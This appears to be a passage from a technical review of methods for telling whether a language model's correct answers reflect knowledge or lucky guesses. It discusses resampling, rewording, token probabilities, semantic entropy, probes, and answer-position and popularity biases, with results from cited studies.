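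Trying many decoding settings makes lucky hits even more likely. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five settings make 450 combinations. If the attempts were independent, a guess with a 1% chance of success would almost certainly be right at least once. Real attempts are far from independent, so this overstates the problem. Still, the ten low-temperature answers that Kim and colleagues recommend are much safer, because a guess with a 1% chance succeeds at least once in ten independent tries only about 10% of the time.

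Other evidence suggests that the recoverable errors were not all lucky hits. If the model had an independent 5% chance of guessing correctly on each paraphrase, the share of recovered errors would roughly double between ten and 30 paraphrases, but few labels changed after about ten. Seven existing methods for reducing errors, which saw only the original question, corrected about 30% of recoverable errors on average and 4% of persistent ones. The two groups therefore differ, but a question with an easily guessed answer would also be easier to correct by chance.

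Kim and colleagues sorted only the errors in this way. If the original answer was correct, they labeled the question as free of hallucination however the model answered the rewordings, so their labels can't identify lucky guesses. The recovery rates still suggest that such guesses exist. Suppose a model has a 17% chance of answering correctly under any wording, including the original. Of 100 such questions, it will get about 83 wrong the first time, and most of those will count as recoverable errors. It will get the other 17 or so right and get full credit, though it was no more likely to answer those correctly than the rest.

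### Rewording compared with asking again

Rewording takes more work than resampling and, in a recent comparison, was slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested both approaches on 16 models, along with a third that puts a neutral sentence before the unchanged question. For example, before asking which EP Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release an EP during any year of their career. The table gives the average AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

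| Test | Same prompt repeated | Question reworded | Neutral sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long answers) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

Rewording scored lower than repetition on all six tests, though never by more than 0.034. Paraphrases that changed the question's meaning may explain some of the difference. Some may even come from lucky guesses that rewording correctly flagged, because these scores count those flags as false alarms.

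The neutral sentence did best on every test, but the score that Wu and colleagues compute from it can miss lucky guesses. It measures how much the distribution of answers shifts between 30 samples with the original prompt and 30 with the added sentences. In principle, a model that guesses evenly among five dates in both conditions shows no shift and gets a perfect score. A checker looking for lucky guesses could use the same altered prompts but count how often the model repeats its original answer.

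Combining rewording with token probabilities can improve calibration. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested models on 7,731 facts from Wikidata. They wrote each fact as a statement in five ways, inserted each candidate answer into each version, and had the model score the resulting statements. For each wording, the model's confidence in an answer was that answer's share of the total probability. To score the final answer, they added its confidences from the wordings in which it ranked first and divided by five. If "Afghanistan" ranks first in four wordings, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its score is 3.0 / 5, or 0.60, even though it ranks first in 80% of the wordings.

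For Qwen3.5-9B, this average reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.114 with a single wording to 0.034. Its Brier score was 0.095, compared with 0.155 for a single wording and 0.153 for the share of wordings that agreed, so agreement alone barely improved on a single wording for this model. Five wordings allow only five levels of agreement, and a model can choose the same answer every time even when its confidence is low.

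These results may not apply to open questions, because the models chose from fixed lists of candidates. Kissling and colleagues also took the final answer from the wording with the lowest confidence, whereas a checker would usually start with an answer the model has already given.

### When the check itself depends on the wording

Changing a prompt can alter a confidence signal as well as an answer. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested six methods for judging whether a model knows the answer to a question, including token probability, stated confidence, and asking the model whether it needed more information. They ran each method on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then again after making changes that should not affect what a model knows: adding extra spaces or typos, shuffling the options, or putting a worked example before the question.

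Shuffling the options was the most disruptive of the three small changes. With Mistral-7B, token probability classified 75% of the questions the same way before and after shuffling, but most of these were questions it classified as known. Of the questions it flagged as unknown in at least one version, it flagged only 28% in both. The model's answers also changed, and Mistral gave the same answer to only 66% of the questions classified as known both times. For OLMo-2-7B, the figure was 10%, below the 25% expected from random choice among four options.

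The worked example had the largest effect on the method of asking the model whether it needed more information. The reply in the example was "No", and the models seem to have copied it. With Mistral, only 2% of the questions flagged in either version were flagged in both.

These changes were not visible in overall scores, just as the flips in correct answers were not visible in average accuracy. In one method, the model judged its own answer. This method scored 0.50 at detecting knowledge gaps in Mistral, both on the original prompts and on average after the three small changes. Of the questions it flagged before or after shuffling, however, fewer than half were flagged both times. Anyone using a confidence signal to flag lucky answers should therefore compute it for several wordings or option orders and treat a flag that appears in only one as weak evidence.

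## When a steady, confident answer is not knowledge

Resampling, token probabilities, stated confidence and rewording all treat an answer as more reliable if the model keeps giving it or gives it a high probability, but a guess can meet both conditions. A language model can always give the most common answer for a type of fact, as the baseline of Elazar and colleagues does. When such a guess is correct, these signals may all fail to flag it.

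### How a guess becomes steady

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) distinguishes four things a model may be doing when it completes a sentence: recalling the exact fact, applying a shallow heuristic, guessing while uncertain, or writing ordinary text that states no fact. A heuristic can produce correct completions very steadily, though earlier studies had assumed that a model recalls the fact whenever its completion is correct.

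One such heuristic is to give the most common answer for that type of question. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) compared language models with a baseline that ranked answers by how often they occurred for each type of fact, ignoring the subject of the question.

Suppose a checker asks a model where each of 100 minor Danish painters was born, and the right answer is Copenhagen for 35 of them. The model has learned that Danish painters often come from Copenhagen but nothing about these particular painters, so it answers "Copenhagen" every time. When the checker samples ten answers to each question, all ten agree, so the semantic entropy is zero, and rewording the question doesn't change the answer. The token probability is close to one, and the model may well state a confidence of 95%. The 35 correct answers are lucky guesses that pass all of these checks.

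The test could also include 100 questions that the model knows and always answers correctly, and another 100 on which it gives varied, wrong answers. The signals would then give the highest score to the 100 known answers, the 35 lucky ones and the 65 wrong "Copenhagen" answers, and a low score to the other 100 errors. The AUROC would be 0.80 for separating right from wrong answers, which would look respectable in a published comparison, but 0.5, no better than chance, for separating known answers from lucky ones.

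This can happen even when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose it assigns 35% to Copenhagen and 5% to each of 13 other towns, and each name is a single token. At temperature 1, Copenhagen will come up in about a third of the samples. At 0.5 its share rises to 79%, and at 0.3 to 98%. A low temperature can therefore make the model give the same guess consistently, and post-training that concentrates probability on the leading answer can have the same effect.

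A checker can look for this kind of guessing by asking the same question about other Danish painters, including one with an invented name. If the model answers "Copenhagen" for nearly all of them, its answer about the original painter is weak evidence of knowledge, though it may still know that fact. If it correctly names other towns for the other real painters, "Copenhagen" is more likely to reflect something it has learned about the original one.

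### Favorite positions and familiar names

On multiple-choice tests, a model can also guess steadily by favoring one answer position. *SCOPE* (2025) measured these preferences in eight models. On questions with four options, the ChatGPT and LLaMA models most often favored the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. With five options, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the fourth or fifth instead of the first, so a preference measured with one number of options may not apply to another.

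Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on about 14,000 MMLU questions. They ran the test four times at temperature zero, with the correct answer always at A in the first run, always at B in the second, and so on. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst runs.

| Model | Letter only | Letter only, after five worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
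|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The largest figure means that Qwen3-1.7B answered at least 57 of every 100 questions correctly when the correct answer was option A but incorrectly when it was option B. Repeating each question with the options in their original order would have exposed few of these lucky answers. The worked examples probably contributed to this pattern, since their correct answers may not have been spread evenly across the letters.

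Step-by-step reasoning reduced the differences for most models, but English results may not hold in other languages. With the same reasoning prompt, the difference was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. It is therefore worth shuffling the options even with a strong model.

Shuffling the answer options does not help if the model favors a familiar name. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept each question and its correct answer fixed and varied how famous the three wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. The table gives accuracy on 874 questions that require combining several facts.

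| Model | Correct option least famous | Correct option most famous |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |

For the two commercial models, about nine correct answers per hundred questions seem to depend on the correct option being famous. Part of this effect may be due to obscure wrong options being easier to rule out. The smaller models show no such effect, even though Abdallah and colleagues report a strong bias toward famous options in all of them. Part of their evidence is that 99.8% of errors in one test went to an option more famous than the correct one, but every wrong option in that test was more famous, so this result was almost guaranteed.

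Models answered some questions incorrectly when the correct option was the least famous. They answered about 29% of these correctly when it was the most famous. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that the models knew many of these answers. But random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, and a model that simply picks famous names would also get such questions right by luck.

In one test of 22 open models, the average probability of the chosen option stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however famous the option was, so it did not reflect the fall in accuracy from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones. The design of the test explains much of that fall, since the famous options were usually wrong.

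On real exams, the correct answer may tend to be the more familiar option. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, searched Wikipedia for passages related to each question's options and counted how many were closest in meaning to each option. Always choosing the option with the most passages, without reading the question, scored up to 9 percentage points above random guessing on factual science exams.

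The classical correction for guessing undercounts lucky answers when guesses do better than chance. If a guesser on a four-option test is right 34% of the time instead of 25%, a score of 70% implies that 22% of the correct answers were lucky, rather than 14%.

### Wrong answers that never change

A steady but wrong guess is a self-consistent error. Such errors are easier to study than steady lucky guesses because an answer key exposes them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong greedy answers from nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, then drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 for each question a model had answered wrongly. They counted an error as self-consistent only if all 15 samples meant the same thing as the greedy answer.

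Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, and resampling will catch a smaller share of those mistakes.

The low temperature inflates the count. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 90% at temperature 1 and one other answer has the remaining 10%. All 15 samples will match about 21% of the time at temperature 1, but about 83% of the time at temperature 0.5.

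If steady guessing causes some of these errors, it must also produce some correct answers. In the example of the painters, there are 35 lucky answers for every 65 self-consistent errors. That ratio won't hold in general, because a model can also repeat a misconception from its training text, which adds errors but no lucky answers. Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes these errors.

They then tested how well several signals separate correct answers from each kind of error, using equal numbers of the two. The table gives each signal's AUROC, averaged over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ.

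| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe with a second model's probe added | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They selected wrong answers whose samples all agreed, which gives an entropy of zero. No correct answer can score lower, so at best the two groups tie and the AUROC is 0.5. If 10% of the correct answers have samples that disagree, it falls to 0.45. The individual AUROCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they could exceed 0.5 only because the entropy was calculated from a new set of ten samples. The selection helped semantic entropy on the inconsistent errors, since each had at least one sample that disagreed.

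The drop in the other signals is more informative, because the researchers did not use them to select the errors. Token probability was only slightly better than chance on self-consistent errors. P(True) and the probes retained some signal, so there is often some evidence of a problem even when the answer never changes. None of these results measures how well a signal separates steady lucky guesses from known answers, because both counted as correct.

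### Asking a second model

Tan and colleagues noticed that different models rarely make the same mistakes, so they looked for help outside the model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure compares one pair of models in one direction, and the low overlap may be partly because the Llama model is five times as large and knows more of the answers.

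The cross-model probe uses two classifiers. One takes as input the hidden state of the model that wrote the answer. The other takes the hidden state of a second model, the verifier, after it processes the same question and answer. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores, with the weight chosen on separate validation questions. The verifier doesn't generate any text, so this takes much less computation than sampling from a second model. But the method requires access to both models' hidden states and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

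On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, the model's own probe detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama-3.1-70B as a verifier raised the AUROC to 0.879, but the Llama probe alone reached 0.874. When Qwen2.5-72B was the verifier, the best weighting gave the original model no weight. Most of the gain from these large verifiers may therefore come from replacing the original model's probe with one from a more knowledgeable model.

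The smaller verifiers give better evidence that two models can complement each other. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of only 0.813 by itself, lower than that of the original model's probe, but combining the two probes raised the AUROC to 0.845.

Comparing answers with a second model may be less useful for catching lucky guesses based on common answers. If two models learned from similar text, both may have learned that Danish painters usually come from Copenhagen. Zotos and colleagues cite evidence that even models from different families give very similar replies to open-ended requests. So agreement between two models does not rule out a shared guess, though disagreement is a good reason to examine an answer.

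### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that models had consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after an irrelevant introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project or a student named Bob who only needs to pass a test. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors were above the threshold for a confident answer, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

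A later version of the study, *HACK*, replaced these introductions with 56 more realistic prompts and found a range of 9% to 43%. Simhi and colleagues found that a set of ten realistic prompts led to errors in 4% to 11% of cases on questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. Even instructions to be truthful could cause mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

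The range of 9% to 43% depends on the threshold. Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that separated correct answers from errors with the fewest mistakes, but some errors will fall on the wrong side of any threshold unless the separation is perfect. Better evidence of a real pattern is that the same confident errors recurred with different prompts. On Natural Questions, the average overlap between the confident errors from two kinds of prompt was 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for randomly chosen errors.

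Post-training made confidence less useful for spotting errors. In one setting, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

These studies define knowledge by consistency, so some of the answers they count as known may have been steady lucky guesses. When asked which ocean contains the Java Trench, Mistral-7B correctly answered "Indian Ocean" with the original prompt, but answered "Pacific Ocean" when instructed to be factual. It may have known the answer and failed to retrieve it the second time. With so few oceans to choose from, it may also have been guessing both times, with each prompt making a different guess more likely.

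Simhi and colleagues checked their categories by shifting the models' hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that the models had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly. The difference suggests that the models knew more of the answers in the first group. But most errors in both groups remained, so the intervention can't confirm that a model knew any particular answer.

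### When post-training makes every answer the same

Some post-trained models repeat themselves so often that resampling provides little information. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples at temperature 1 for each of 200 TruthfulQA questions. For Qwen3-14B, all ten formed a single cluster on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for its base version.

Other post-trained models showed the effect at much lower rates: 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 4.0% for Zephyr-7B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3-8B. The training recipe seems to matter. In the series of models that led to Zephyr, the rate was zero for the base model, 1.5% after training on example responses and 4.0% after direct preference optimization. Tulu-3 was also trained with direct preference optimization, but on different data, and its rate barely rose. Liu could not compare the stages for Qwen3-14B, which had by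 far the highest rate, because its developers had not released the intermediate versions.

The figures also depend on the clustering method. Liu's main method groups answers that share enough pairs of adjacent letters, so it measures similarity of wording more than of meaning. An entailment model put all ten answers in one cluster on only 6% to 9% of the same 200 questions, probably because it separated answers that differed in small details. On the full set of 790 questions, the rate was 40% with letter pairs and 79% when Liu compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning.

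The comparison with the base model has the same weakness. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 clusters on average, but many of these clusters may have differed only in wording.

Answer length matters too. With a 40-token limit, Qwen3-14B's sampled answers all fell into a single cluster for 32% of 50 questions, compared with 8% at 200 tokens. Liu also reports 33.5% at 200 tokens on a set of 200 questions, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

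Answers that all fall into a single cluster can be correct. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model said in all ten samples that they pass through harmlessly, which is true. But a misconception or a lucky guess can produce the same perfect agreement. Before relying on resampling, a checker should find out how often the model gives identical answers to questions it is known to get wrong.

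### Two ways to recover a signal

Token probabilities may still vary when the sampled answers agree. On questions where Qwen3-14B's answers all fell into one semantic cluster, Liu found that average token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.603, a weak signal but better than semantic entropy's 0.5.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it computes probabilities. Converting logits to probabilities keeps the differences between the scores but discards their overall level. If only two tokens are possible, logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues argue that the level contains useful information, because logits tend to be higher on material that the model has seen often in training.

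The energy of each sampled answer is the average negative logit of its tokens. The energy of a semantic cluster is the sum of its answers' energies divided by the total number of samples. Low energy indicates confidence. Even when every sample has the same meaning, the energy can differ from one question to another.

The method was tested on Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, using TriviaQA and a set of Chinese factual questions. On questions where all the sampled answers fell into one cluster, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was between 0.589 and 0.667. On all questions, it was 0.748 to 0.810, compared with 0.696 to 0.774 for semantic entropy. These gains are useful, but the method would still miss many errors.

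The method also needs raw logits, which usually means running an open model. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does not directly control the overall level of the logits, which the method relies on. A threshold that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

Another approach is to retrain the model so that its errors vary more. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that when Llama-3-8B was wrong on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, it gave the same answer in all ten runs about 12% of the time. They trained models on several wordings of the correct answer to each question. In a second method, they trained models to prefer a varied list of equivalent answers over a repetitive one.

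After training on examples that varied only in wording, the models gave answers that also varied more in meaning, especially when they were wrong. With the threshold set to pass 80% of correct answers, this training cut the share of wrong answers that also passed from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of search questions, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with ordinary training on single answers for comparison.

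| Training | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NQ-Open | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 0.676 | 69.3% |
| Single answers | 0.775 | 0.745 | 55.5% |
| Varied wordings | 0.807 | 0.711 | 60.8% |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.816 | 0.746 | 69.5% |

The preference method looks best because it improved detection without reducing accuracy. But on NQ-Open, ordinary training raised the AUROC almost as much, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Li, Dai and Li did not measure how the method affects lucky guesses. Preference training might expose some steady lucky guesses by making the model give other answers, but it could also make known answers look less steady. Retraining also changes the model, so a checker would no longer be testing exactly the one that gave the original answer.

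### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long response, an early mistake can make later ones look certain. Suppose a model writing a biography wrongly states that a painter studied in Lyon. It may then name a teacher and a first exhibition there. Each new claim fits the earlier text, so the model can give it a high probability without any knowledge of the painter. A later claim could also be true by luck and have an equally high probability.

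In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested whether semantic entropy misses steady, confident errors. Four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long factual responses, and Chakrabarti used web search to identify unsupported claims. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on those that began a run. There were 10,900 follow-on claims and 2,858 first claims overall. The ratio of follow-on to first claims was six to one in the smallest model and about two to one in the largest.

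Chakrabarti concludes that signals from the model itself don't reveal these errors, but the comparison can't establish this because it covers only unsupported claims. Semantic entropy may still have been higher on the follow-on errors than on true claims. The comparison does show that a threshold chosen to catch first errors will catch fewer of the later ones. Asking about each claim in a new conversation, without the earlier text, would remove one source of this false certainty.

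Chakrabarti also compared the models' token probabilities with those of a stronger model. After the first unsupported claim began, the writing model's token entropy halved within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. A measure based on that disagreement separated tokens in unsupported claims from those in supported ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. The stronger model therefore provided some evidence after the writing model's own uncertainty had dropped, but not enough to identify individual errors reliably.

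## When an unsteady answer still rests on knowledge

Suppose someone asks a model for an animal that lives in the desert. It names a camel, and ten new samples name ten other desert animals. All eleven answers are correct, but a checker who relied on the agreement rate or semantic entropy would flag "camel" as a lucky guess. To avoid this mistake, the checker needs to find out why the answers vary.

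### Questions with more than one acceptable answer

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured how much less reliable uncertainty measures are on questions with several right answers. They wrote 539 questions with a single right answer, then a version of each that accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They scored 16 uncertainty measures by how well each picked out wrong answers to reject, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 on the single-answer questions to 0.43 on the multiple-answer versions, and the score for stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

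The drop occurs because a model that divides its probability evenly among N right answers gives each one only 1/N, however well it knows them all. The checker should therefore count all acceptable answers together. If nine of ten samples name real desert animals, the model's success rate is 90%, even if no animal comes up twice. A high success rate is weaker evidence of knowledge if most plausible guesses would also be right. A checker who doesn't have a list of acceptable answers can add a detail to the question that leaves only one right answer, then resample. A steady answer to the narrower question suggests that the answers varied because the original question allowed several.

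Different names for one answer can split its token probability in the same way. In an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24 and the first tokens of two other accepted names 0.13 and 0.12. A competing answer beginning with "Mos" had 0.31, so greedy decoding chose it, although the cathedral's names had about 0.50 in total.

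Yeom and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models put a probability of at least 0.2 on the first tokens of the right answer in 16% to 47% of their errors. This overstates how often the models knew the answer, because in about 80% of these cases the model chose a matching first token but then wrote something else, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A shared first name is poor evidence of knowledge, so the checker should merge complete answers, not just their first tokens.

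Answers can also differ in their level of detail. If a model is asked where someone was born and answers "Vienna" four times and "Austria" six times, the agreement rate for "Vienna" is 40%, but none of the answers conflict. A follow-up question should therefore ask for the city. If the model then answers "Vienna" every time, it probably knew the birthplace. If it gives a mix of "Vienna", "Graz" and "Linz", it may know only the country, and the original "Vienna" may have been a lucky guess.

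An ambiguous question needs clarifying before anyone can judge the answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model that knows the champions of several sports could name a different one each time. Specifying the sport and league should make its answers steady, and if they still vary, ambiguity was not the main problem.

But ambiguous questions often get steady answers. When Goloburda and colleagues removed a necessary detail from their questions, as Sadi and colleagues had done, the models almost never asked for clarification. They usually settled on one interpretation, and most measures showed less uncertainty than on questions the models got wrong. So steady answers don't show that a question is clear. *From Answers to Interpretations* recommends listing a question's plausible interpretations without answering it. Its method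 detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of only 0.63, so a person should read the question too.

### High temperature and habitual hedging

A high temperature can make a model vary answers that it would otherwise give reliably. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.) compared greedy answers with samples at temperature 1 on difficult factual questions. Gemma-2-9B's greedy answer was right on 22.7% of the questions, but a random sample was right 11.3% of the time. Samples were therefore right at most about half the time, on average, on the questions where the greedy answer was right. The most common answer among 1,000 samples was right on 22.6% of the questions, which suggests that sampling made the model's top answer less frequent but usually still the most common.

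Lowering the temperature makes both known answers and common guesses steadier, so the checker should also lower it on similar questions about invented people or places. If the original answer becomes steady while the others stay scattered, the higher temperature probably caused a known answer to be wrongly flagged as a guess. If both become steady, the test can't show whether the original answer was known or guessed.

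Hedging words can cause a correct answer to be wrongly flagged as a guess, even when the answer never changes. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, describe a case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 had to choose between two ways to trigger a sneeze. In all five samples it correctly chose looking into sunlight. When a separate prompt told it to include uncertainty phrases, it chose sunlight again but wrote "I think" and said it was "not completely confident". A score based on these phrases was much lower, although the answer was still correct.

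The prompt asked for hedges, so their presence is weak evidence that the model was unsure. The hedges may also have been accurate, since one of the five samples mentioned that sunlight triggers the reflex only in some people.

Duan and colleagues also estimated how often answers containing each phrase were right. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they assigned "not completely confident" a probability of 0.003 on medical questions and 0.76 on science questions. The gap may partly reflect small numbers of examples, but it makes a fixed table of probabilities for phrases risky to use. It is better to compare hedged and unhedged answers to similar questions that someone has verified. If both are right equally often, the hedging is probably a habit, but it deserves more weight if hedged answers are wrong more often.

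### Hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*

Sometimes a model can recognize a correct answer but rarely produces it, even when the question is clear and the settings are reasonable. *Inside-Out* aims to measure this gap. It defines knowledge, K, as the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the correct one scores higher, so the same model's K can differ greatly between scoring methods.

Gekhman and colleagues used three scores based on the model's outputs: the probability of the answer, that probability corrected for length, and P(True). A fourth score came from a probe that read the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and a proposed answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score such as the probe's gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on outputs.

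The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. They chose questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors because these are hard to guess and usually have only one correct answer. For every question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another model judged which were correct. For 64% of the questions, none of the collected answers matched the official one, so the researchers added it.

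One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", ranked against four wrong ones by Gemma's scores.

| Score | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Length-corrected probability | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
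| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so a perfect ranking does not imply high confidence. Adding the word "bus" to the question would test whether the ambiguity caused the difficulty.

The probe's average K was higher than that of the best output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral.

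On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Yet on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the official answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The share was still 7.2% when counting only cases where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the official one had a probability below 1%. Chance is unlikely to explain most of these cases. Questions about spouses averaged more than 200 distinct candidate answers, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. With only four wrong candidates, though, it would do so one time in five.

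### Whether the probe adds something of its own

The probe is unlikely to have supplied facts that the model lacks, even though it learns from labeled examples. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions, removed overlaps with the test questions, and used a linear classifier, which has little capacity to store facts. Information about whom a particular person married must have come from the model's hidden state.

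The probe may still detect something other than knowledge. Its correct training examples were greedy answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, so it may partly have learned to prefer ordinary-looking answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from training, not whether the result is true. A false answer based on a strong association can therefore look much like a fact in the hidden states. Ranking answers to the same question reduces this problem but does not remove it.

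A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information when it answers. The probe reads the model's hidden state after the model has been given the answer, so it tests recognition rather than recall. To test for use, researchers would have to change the relevant part of the hidden state and see whether the model's answers change.

P(True) doesn't depend on a trained probe, and it ranked answers better than either version of answer probability in every setting. The models could therefore often recognize answers that they were unlikely to produce. The objection applies mainly to the further gap between P(True) and the probe, which was small for Llama.

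The practical benefit was also modest. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. At least one sample was correct on 44.3% of the questions, so on about a fifth of them the model produced a right answer but the probe scored a wrong one higher. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing may account for such cases. A correct answer is likely to be a lucky guess if it rarely appears among the samples and the probe also scores it below a wrong one.

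### Recall that depends on the cue

Behavioral tests can look for stored facts without a probe. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to each question. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually completed it correctly when given the preceding text from the original article. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of its four test questions correctly, two in each direction. For example, a model might name the venue where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

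The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model. The models had apparently learned the connections but had trouble producing them in reverse.

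A recognition test is therefore a useful follow-up. The checker can ask the model eight times to choose between its original answer and three wrong answers it gave in other samples, shuffling the options each time. A model guessing evenly among the four options would get at least five right only 2.7% of the time. If it could rule out two of the wrong answers and guessed between the remaining options, that would rise to 36%. Requiring all eight to be right is safer, because that model would succeed only 0.4% of the time. Asking about another subject with the same options helps rule out a preference for one name.

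Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning, in models built for it, recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of those that were not stored. An answer that becomes steady with reasoning is therefore more likely to rest on knowledge, although the model may also have inferred it from other facts.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with simple facts. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on a version of SimpleQA was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, so part of the benefit comes from extra computation. Recalling related facts helped further, but invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely. The checker should therefore verify the facts in the reasoning and count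 the final answers. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can by default, so it's worth adding an explicit instruction to think step by step.

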